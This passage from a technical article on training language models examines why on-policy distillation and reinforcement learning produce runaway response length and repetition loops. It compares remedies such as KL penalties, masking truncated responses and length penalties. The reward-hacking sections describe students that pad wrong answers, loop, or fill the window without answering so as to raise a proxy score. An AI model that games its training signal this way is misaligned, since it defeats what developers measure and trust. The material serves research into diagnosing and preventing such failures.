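The KL term in Stable-OPD changes where training settles. At a single prefix, minimising the reverse KL to the teacher plus $\beta$ times the KL to the reference model gives

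$$\pi_\theta \propto \pi_T^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the teacher has two thirds of the influence and the starting model one third, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the starting model would stop 80% of the time after its answer. The next table shows where the student settles if the teacher would stop 20% of the time, and if mismatched end tokens make the teacher appear to stop once in 50,000:

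| $\beta$ | Teacher stops 20% of the time | Teacher appears to stop once in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.002% |
| 0.001 | 20% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.9% |

A penalty coefficient of 0.001 has almost no effect here, which is consistent with Cui and colleagues' run collapsing despite a penalty of that size. With a coefficient of 0.5, the mismatched student would still write about 850 unnecessary tokens on average if its stopping probability stayed constant, but it would rarely fill a large token budget. The penalty limits the excess length but doesn't correct the teacher's score.

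He, Lei and colleagues report a much stronger effect than Luo and colleagues did. Under direct OPD, Intern-S2-Preview's responses became longer, more repetitive and more often truncated. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.5 reduced truncation almost to zero, and the student's best checkpoint scored 38.5% on the proof benchmark, up from 21.7% before training. When they instead ignored the teacher's scores for the end token and the token that closes the model's reasoning, the best score was 38.1%, but truncation still rose sharply later in training. Using both safeguards gave the 44.5% mentioned above.

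The same coefficient may not work elsewhere. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), which studies rollouts written partly by the teacher, found no visible effect from a reference penalty with the same coefficient. It used a loss over the whole vocabulary, so the coefficient may have produced a different balance between that loss and the penalty.

Too strong a penalty stops the student from learning. When He, Lei and colleagues distilled SU-01 into GLM-4.7-Flash, penalty coefficients of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 gave scores of 37.2%, 39.7% and 38.0% on the proof benchmark. The penalty also preserves the starting model's faults. If that model would continue a loop after several repeats, the penalty does not train the student to break out of it.

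### Leaving truncated responses out

Developers can exclude, or mask, truncated responses by giving them a weight of zero:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if response } i \text{ contains an end token,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The effect of masking truncated responses depends on how they would otherwise have affected the loss. OPD doesn't penalise a truncated response for lacking an answer and uses only the teacher's scores for its tokens, so masking mostly removes text that may sustain the loop. Masking raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points in Cui and colleagues' collapsing run, by 0.51 points with an 8B teacher, and by 2.58 points with a 30B teacher. But only about 10% of responses in the collapsing run still contributed to the loss, so the compute used to generate the rest was wasted.

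In reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, masking removes the penalty for failing to finish, as in the Skywork runs described earlier. It therefore helps most when the length limit cuts off sound reasoning, and least when the limit mainly cuts off loops.

Results at different token limits fit this explanation. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement-learning techniques, found that masking clearly helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but came with longer responses when it was 20,000. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking helped stabilise training, but that in the 32,000-token stage, the model trained without masking did better and wrote more concisely.

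Masking only some truncated responses keeps some of the pressure on the model to finish. Li, Huang and colleagues mask truncated responses unless they are repetitive. In their coding experiments, masking every truncated response made performance rise quickly and then fall. The selective mask avoided that rapid fall and ended with better performance than masking all truncated responses or none.

*DAPO* also proposes a graded punishment, which grows as a response nears the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a variant:

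$$r_i \leftarrow r_i - \lambda \max\left(0,\ \frac{|o_i| - L_{\text{safe}}}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{safe}}}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a safe length of 6,000 tokens and a maximum of 8,000, a right answer of 7,000 tokens scores 0.5 instead of 1. Answers below 6,000 tokens lose nothing, so the length penalty does not reward extreme brevity. It can also give different scores to wrong answers that finish at different lengths. But if every response in a group reaches the maximum, they all lose the same amount, and GRPO still has no signal.

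### Penalties on length and repetition

A penalty on the whole response discourages length from the first token. *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) trains an agent that searches images in several steps, and subtracts $\lambda$ from its reward for each step. When a correct result earns a reward of 1, another step is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than $\lambda$. A penalty of 0.02 shortened the searches without lowering accuracy on one test set, but 0.05 made the agent less accurate.

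In GRPO, even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect. If four wrong answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, their rewards differ only because of the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is. Training therefore rewards stopping sooner on problems the model never solves. The same happens when every answer is right. Shorter answers are usually desirable there, but they can eventually become too short.

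*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that overly aggressive length penalties removed reasoning before the model had adjusted, and that training on very easy problems made reasoning length collapse quickly. Its own method, which applied the penalty to only some groups of responses, shortened reasoning by 47.3% and raised accuracy by 1.48%. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) also warns that accuracy collapses once responses fall below the length a model needs.

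The 2025 survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes several safeguards. Some methods penalise length only in correct answers, switch the penalty off when accuracy drops, or adjust its strength as accuracy changes. One limits the bonus for short correct answers to prevent an early "length collapse".

*Anti-Length Shift* shortens only unusually long responses to problems that the model already solves every time. Suppose 15 right answers have 1,000 tokens and one has 6,000. The cutoff, three standard deviations above the mean, is about 4,900 tokens. The method cuts the long response there and grades it again. If the cut removed the final answer, that response gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. Responses to hard problems, on which some answers are wrong, keep their full length.

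Simple truncation may be enough if the rest of the training works well. In *DLER* (2025), NVIDIA researchers used a fixed limit as the only length penalty and blamed earlier losses of accuracy on noisy advantages, falling entropy and too few useful rewards. Correcting these problems let them cut output length by more than 70% and exceed the accuracy of all their earlier baselines. So shorter reasoning is not always the cause when accuracy falls.

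A repetition penalty, such as the one Yeo and colleagues used, applies only to repeated text, so it doesn't discourage new reasoning. But a model can avoid the penalty by restating an idea in new words, and the penalty can also discourage useful repetition, such as similar lines of code. Nor does it remove the cause of the repetition, which for Yeo and colleagues was their own length reward.

### Causes and symptoms

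A remedy that removes a cause of the loop in one run can merely hide it in another. For example, a shorter budget removes a cause if late scores are misleading, but not if the loss penalises the end token from the first step.

| Remedy | What it does to the cause | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Length-neutral loss, merged end tokens | Removes the preference for length it targets | Needs the right diagnosis |
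| Mixed-in solutions | Counteracts it with examples that stop | Needs good solutions, and part of training is no longer on-policy |
| Growing horizon | Postpones exposure to late text | The problem may return as the limit rises |
| Log compression | Slows it | Can preserve the teacher's biases |
| Hard clipping | Slows it, and may remove a false preference | Hides real differences between errors |
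| TIDE | May remove it by teaching missing tokens | Extra settings, and reliance on the teacher |
| KL penalty | Limits its effect | Less learning from the teacher |
| Masking truncated responses | Breaks the feedback in OPD, but can add a cause in reinforcement learning | Wasted rollouts |
| Length and repetition penalties | Oppose it directly | Lost reasoning, or rewording to avoid the penalty |

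A developer can test whether a remedy has removed the cause of the loop or only suppressed it by switching the remedy off late in training and continuing on fresh rollouts. If responses soon grow longer again without becoming more accurate, the objective still favours length. If their length doesn't change, the cause may be gone, or the policy may have moved far enough from the threshold that the loop takes longer to restart.

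## Whether this is reward hacking

Some researchers describe length inflation as hacking. Luo and colleagues write that repetition "may exploit or hack" the teacher's signal, and Yu and colleagues call it "student-induced teacher hacking". The label affects which remedy to try, because optimising the score more accurately makes the model worse if the score is wrong, but helps if the score is sound and the update follows it poorly.

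### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy that they actually optimise. If $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns, the proxy is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

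In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because it never scores a worse result above a better one.

The definition requires only that some change could raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. It applies even if training does not find the best policy for the proxy.

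The definition is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if all randomised policies are allowed, two rewards that each distinguish between some policies are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose users value accuracy but would give up one percentage point to save 1,000 tokens. A reward for accuracy alone ranks a policy that is 51% accurate and uses 5,000 tokens above one that is 50% accurate and uses 1,000, but the users prefer the second. Almost any practical reward is hackable in this sense, though Skalse and colleagues stress that this does not mean hacking will happen.

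*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that depends on a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. Optimising a proxy counts as reward hacking if the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but the optimised policy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

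### Judges, length rewards and GRPO

A judge that favours length fits the first definition well. In the preference training by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, the version without a length term had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled rate than the version with one. If the length-controlled rate is the true objective, the raw rate is hackable. But that version's length-controlled rate was still far higher than before training, so this is not reward hacking under the second definition.

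An explicit length reward can fail both tests. When the reward adds $L/L_{\max}$ to a score of 1 or −1, a model whose short answers are usually wrong can raise its total reward by filling the window and never answering. Its accuracy then falls below its starting level.

Padding a wrong answer, as in the experiments by Yeo and colleagues, is a less clear case. It raises the score without changing accuracy, so it meets the definition of reward hacking only if the designers also care about wasted tokens or if learning to pad makes other answers worse.

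GRPO's division by response length is different because the reward doesn't depend on length. Making a wrong answer longer doesn't raise the reward or, at the start of an update, the objective. The division therefore biases the update, even though the reward may be sound.

### Can a student hack its teacher's score?

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 blog post that helped to popularise the method, calls reverse KL "unhackable". It explains that a low KL always corresponds to a high probability of behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". This doesn't establish that the teacher's behaviour is good, but it seems to rule out a student that achieves a low KL with text the teacher would never produce.

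For the KL between whole responses, the claim is correct near the optimum. The minimum is zero, and the student reaches it only by copying the teacher exactly, including how often the teacher stops. The whole-response KL is also at least as large as the KL between the two models' rates of any particular behaviour. If the teacher loops in 1 response out of 10,000 and the student loops in half of its own, the whole-response KL is at least 3.9 nats. For the KL to fall to 0.01 nats, the student must loop in fewer than 0.4% of its responses.

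The per-token average is much less informative. If the student's normal responses have 500 tokens and its loops have 8,000, those 3.9 nats amount to only 0.0009 nats per token. The per-token average meets the definition of a hackable proxy, and it improved while accuracy fell in the two collapsing runs from *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*.

Even the whole-response KL can give a worse student a better score when neither student is close to the teacher. In the earlier example, the student that gave an empty answer had a mismatch of 9.2 nats, and the one that tried to answer had 10. A student that loops could also score better than the one that tried to answer. Suppose it always writes one particular loop, which the teacher would start once in 10,000 responses and then leave with a probability of 1 in 25,000 at each token. Over 8,000 tokens, its total mismatch is about 9.5 nats. If the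 teacher would leave the loop with a probability of 1 in 2,500 at each token, the total is 12.4 nats, and the looping student scores worse.

The stated objective can favour endless repetition before training reaches the optimum, particularly for a small student that cannot closely match its teacher, but it does not do so at the optimum.

Thinking Machines Lab's implementation also uses a discount factor of zero, so it credits each token only with its own score instead of optimising the whole-response KL. This removes the stopping pressure discussed earlier. The lab acknowledges in its post that a higher discount factor would be more mathematically correct, but reports no improvement from using one.

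One of the post's examples shows how the score depends on context. A student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong, because the ice would melt. The teacher, which can solve the problem, penalises the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which is entirely predictable from the text before it. That is reasonable if the penalties on the earlier tokens teach the student to avoid the mistake. But in a loop, thousands of predictable tokens can follow a single penalised one.

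Yu and colleagues call this dependence on context "hacking" because the student writes the text that makes the teacher's predictions match its own. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar failure on degraded text, where the two models' predictions stay close and the teacher corrects little. Its method ends a rollout when the KL has stayed low for a while. In the paper's maths experiments, this improved performance and substantially shortened the rollouts, so the discarded text was probably of little use.

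KL can be low even when the text is close to random. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports this for forward KL, which equals the student's cross-entropy on the teacher's predictions minus the teacher's entropy. If these are 8.05 and 8.00 nats, the KL is 0.05, although both models are very uncertain about the next token. In the paper's run on medical reasoning, the uncertain region moved later in the response as training went on. The paper suggests that better early tokens gave the teacher better text to score, which improved the tokens after them. Training on fresh rollouts can therefore reinforce good text as well as bad.

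In the post's main experiment, on-policy distillation raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps, after supervised training on 400,000 prompts. The word "unhackable" is too strong for the per-token score, but the method can work well when the student already writes text that the teacher can score reliably.

### Three faults that look alike

**The objective is wrong** when even perfect optimisation gives a bad result, as with a biased judge or a reward for length. Mismatched end tokens also make it wrong if the student cannot learn the teacher's token. In the earlier example, the teacher gave the student's end token a probability of 0.0001% and further text 5%. Always stopping there adds 13.8 nats to the KL, while always continuing adds 3.0 plus whatever mismatch follows. Continuing therefore gives a lower whole-response KL if the rest of the text adds less than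 about 10.8 nats, as a predictable loop easily could. Among the causes of length inflation in on-policy distillation, the end-token mismatch is the closest to ordinary reward hacking.

Training may fail to follow a sound objective because the update is biased or local. GRPO's division by length and crediting each token only with its own score are two examples. The loss over the most likely tokens in *SWE-OPD* had the same kind of fault. A more accurate update would help in all these cases.

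A teacher's scores can be unreliable on unfamiliar text, and a correct update does not fix that. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cut off students' responses at different lengths and let the teacher finish them. When the student's attempt had failed, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the student's part got longer. The paper therefore uses the whole response for distillation when the student succeeds, but only the beginning when it fails.

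*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's predictions after a mistake as a mixture of continuing the failed reasoning for consistency and turning back towards a correct solution. The paper treats loops as a separate problem because, in a loop, the teacher's predictions match the student's.

Recording the whole-response KL during a collapse could help developers tell whether the objective is wrong or the update is biased. This needs no extra computation, since summing the advantages over each response and reversing the sign gives an estimate. If the KL rises while accuracy falls, the update is not optimising the objective. If both fall, the student is improving on the objective but getting worse at the task, which is reward hacking in the usual sense.

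The published figures don't show whether this is reward hacking. In the collapsing pair studied by Cui and colleagues, 99.4% of the trained student's responses were truncated, compared with 2.1% of the teacher's. That difference alone implies a whole-response KL of at least 3.8 nats, so the student ended up far from the optimum. But it may have started even further away, because this pair also had mismatched end tokens.

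### Teacher hacking on fixed data

A student can also copy its teacher's faults without loops. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as training in which the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the true distribution that the teacher imperfectly represents.

To measure this, they used a 3-billion-parameter model as an oracle, whose responses counted as correct by definition. They first fine-tuned a smaller teacher and an even smaller student on the oracle's responses, then distilled the teacher into the student. On new prompts, they measured the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle.

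In the main experiment, which used news summaries, the student trained for 50 epochs on a fixed set of the teacher's responses. Its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This was not ordinary overfitting, because the student did not get worse at matching the teacher on new prompts.

Teacher hacking did not occur when either the teacher or the student wrote fresh responses for every batch. This was also true with reverse KL. Replacing 10% of the fixed data with fresh student text stopped the distance from the oracle from rising, and replacing 50% prevented hacking completely. Stopping training after one to three epochs also worked. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the benefit of fresh text to its diversity. In the summary task, hacking was worse with a fixed set of five responses to each of a fifth of the prompts than with one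 response to every prompt.

This seems to contradict the collapses in on-policy distillation, where fresh student text is part of the problem. But the experiments differ in ways that matter for length:

- **Length limits.** Responses could have at most 80 tokens for translation, 128 for summaries and 256 for general instructions. If normal summaries had 60 tokens and 2.7% of responses looped up to the limit, the loops would make up under 6% of the text, compared with 31% in the earlier toy model.
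- **Weighting.** The loss averaged over each response, so a long response had no more influence than a short one.
- **Stopping.** The teacher and student had both learned from the same oracle's responses, so they had probably learned to end in the same way.

The two failures also have different causes. With fixed data, the student trains on the same few responses too many times. In a collapse, the text is always new, but more and more of it is repetitive. Fresh text helps because it is diverse, and a looping policy no longer produces much diverse text.

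The results are therefore compatible, but the finding that fresh text prevents teacher hacking may not extend to long reasoning. A direct test would repeat the experiment with an oracle that writes responses of several thousand tokens and a student that starts out worse at stopping.

### Incentive or by-product

The word "hacking" also suggests that the student gains something by changing its own training data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a way to check this. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's behaviour changes the distribution of its own inputs. For instance, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Work on performative prediction, discussed earlier, examines the same kind of shift but focuses mainly on whether retraining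 converges.

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not.

One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with a standard policy-gradient method it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best. This selection step revealed the incentive to cooperate, and learners in large populations often did, although each was still trained only on its immediate reward.

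Own-score credit in on-policy distillation is short-sighted in the same way. Suppose a student in the middle of a solution can either write 300 more tokens with an average mismatch of 0.05 nats, or make a first repeat that scores −3.9 and then loop for 7,000 tokens at a mismatch of 0.0004 nats each. Continuing the solution scores −15 in total and looping scores −6.7, so the total score rewards looping. But under own-score credit the first repeat gets only its own −3.9, so it becomes less likely. If loops still become more common, the cause is something else, such as a false penalty on stopping or a teacher that favours further repeats, and the change in the training data is a by-product.

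Full-sum credit would reveal the incentive, since the first repeat would get credit for the low mismatch of everything after it. Using full-sum credit to restore the missing pressure to stop could therefore also teach some students to seek out text that is easy to match. In Gu and colleagues' early experiments, students trained on summed scores learned to produce short or repeated strings, which is consistent with this.

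Neither kind of credit rewards the student for what the next batch will contain, because each update treats the current rollouts as given. Developers can still introduce this incentive by accident if they try many settings and keep the checkpoint with the lowest KL on its own text. This selects for students that have made their text easy to match, much as population-based training selected for cooperation. Choosing checkpoints by accuracy, or by KL on a fixed set of responses, avoids this.

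None of this requires the model to intend anything. In another of Krueger and colleagues' tests, the learner was just two adjustable numbers, its predictions for two random quantities. Population-based training led it to make one prediction worse because that made the other quantity easier to predict later. A language model could in principle represent its training score and plan around it, but the length feedback loop does not depend on its doing so.
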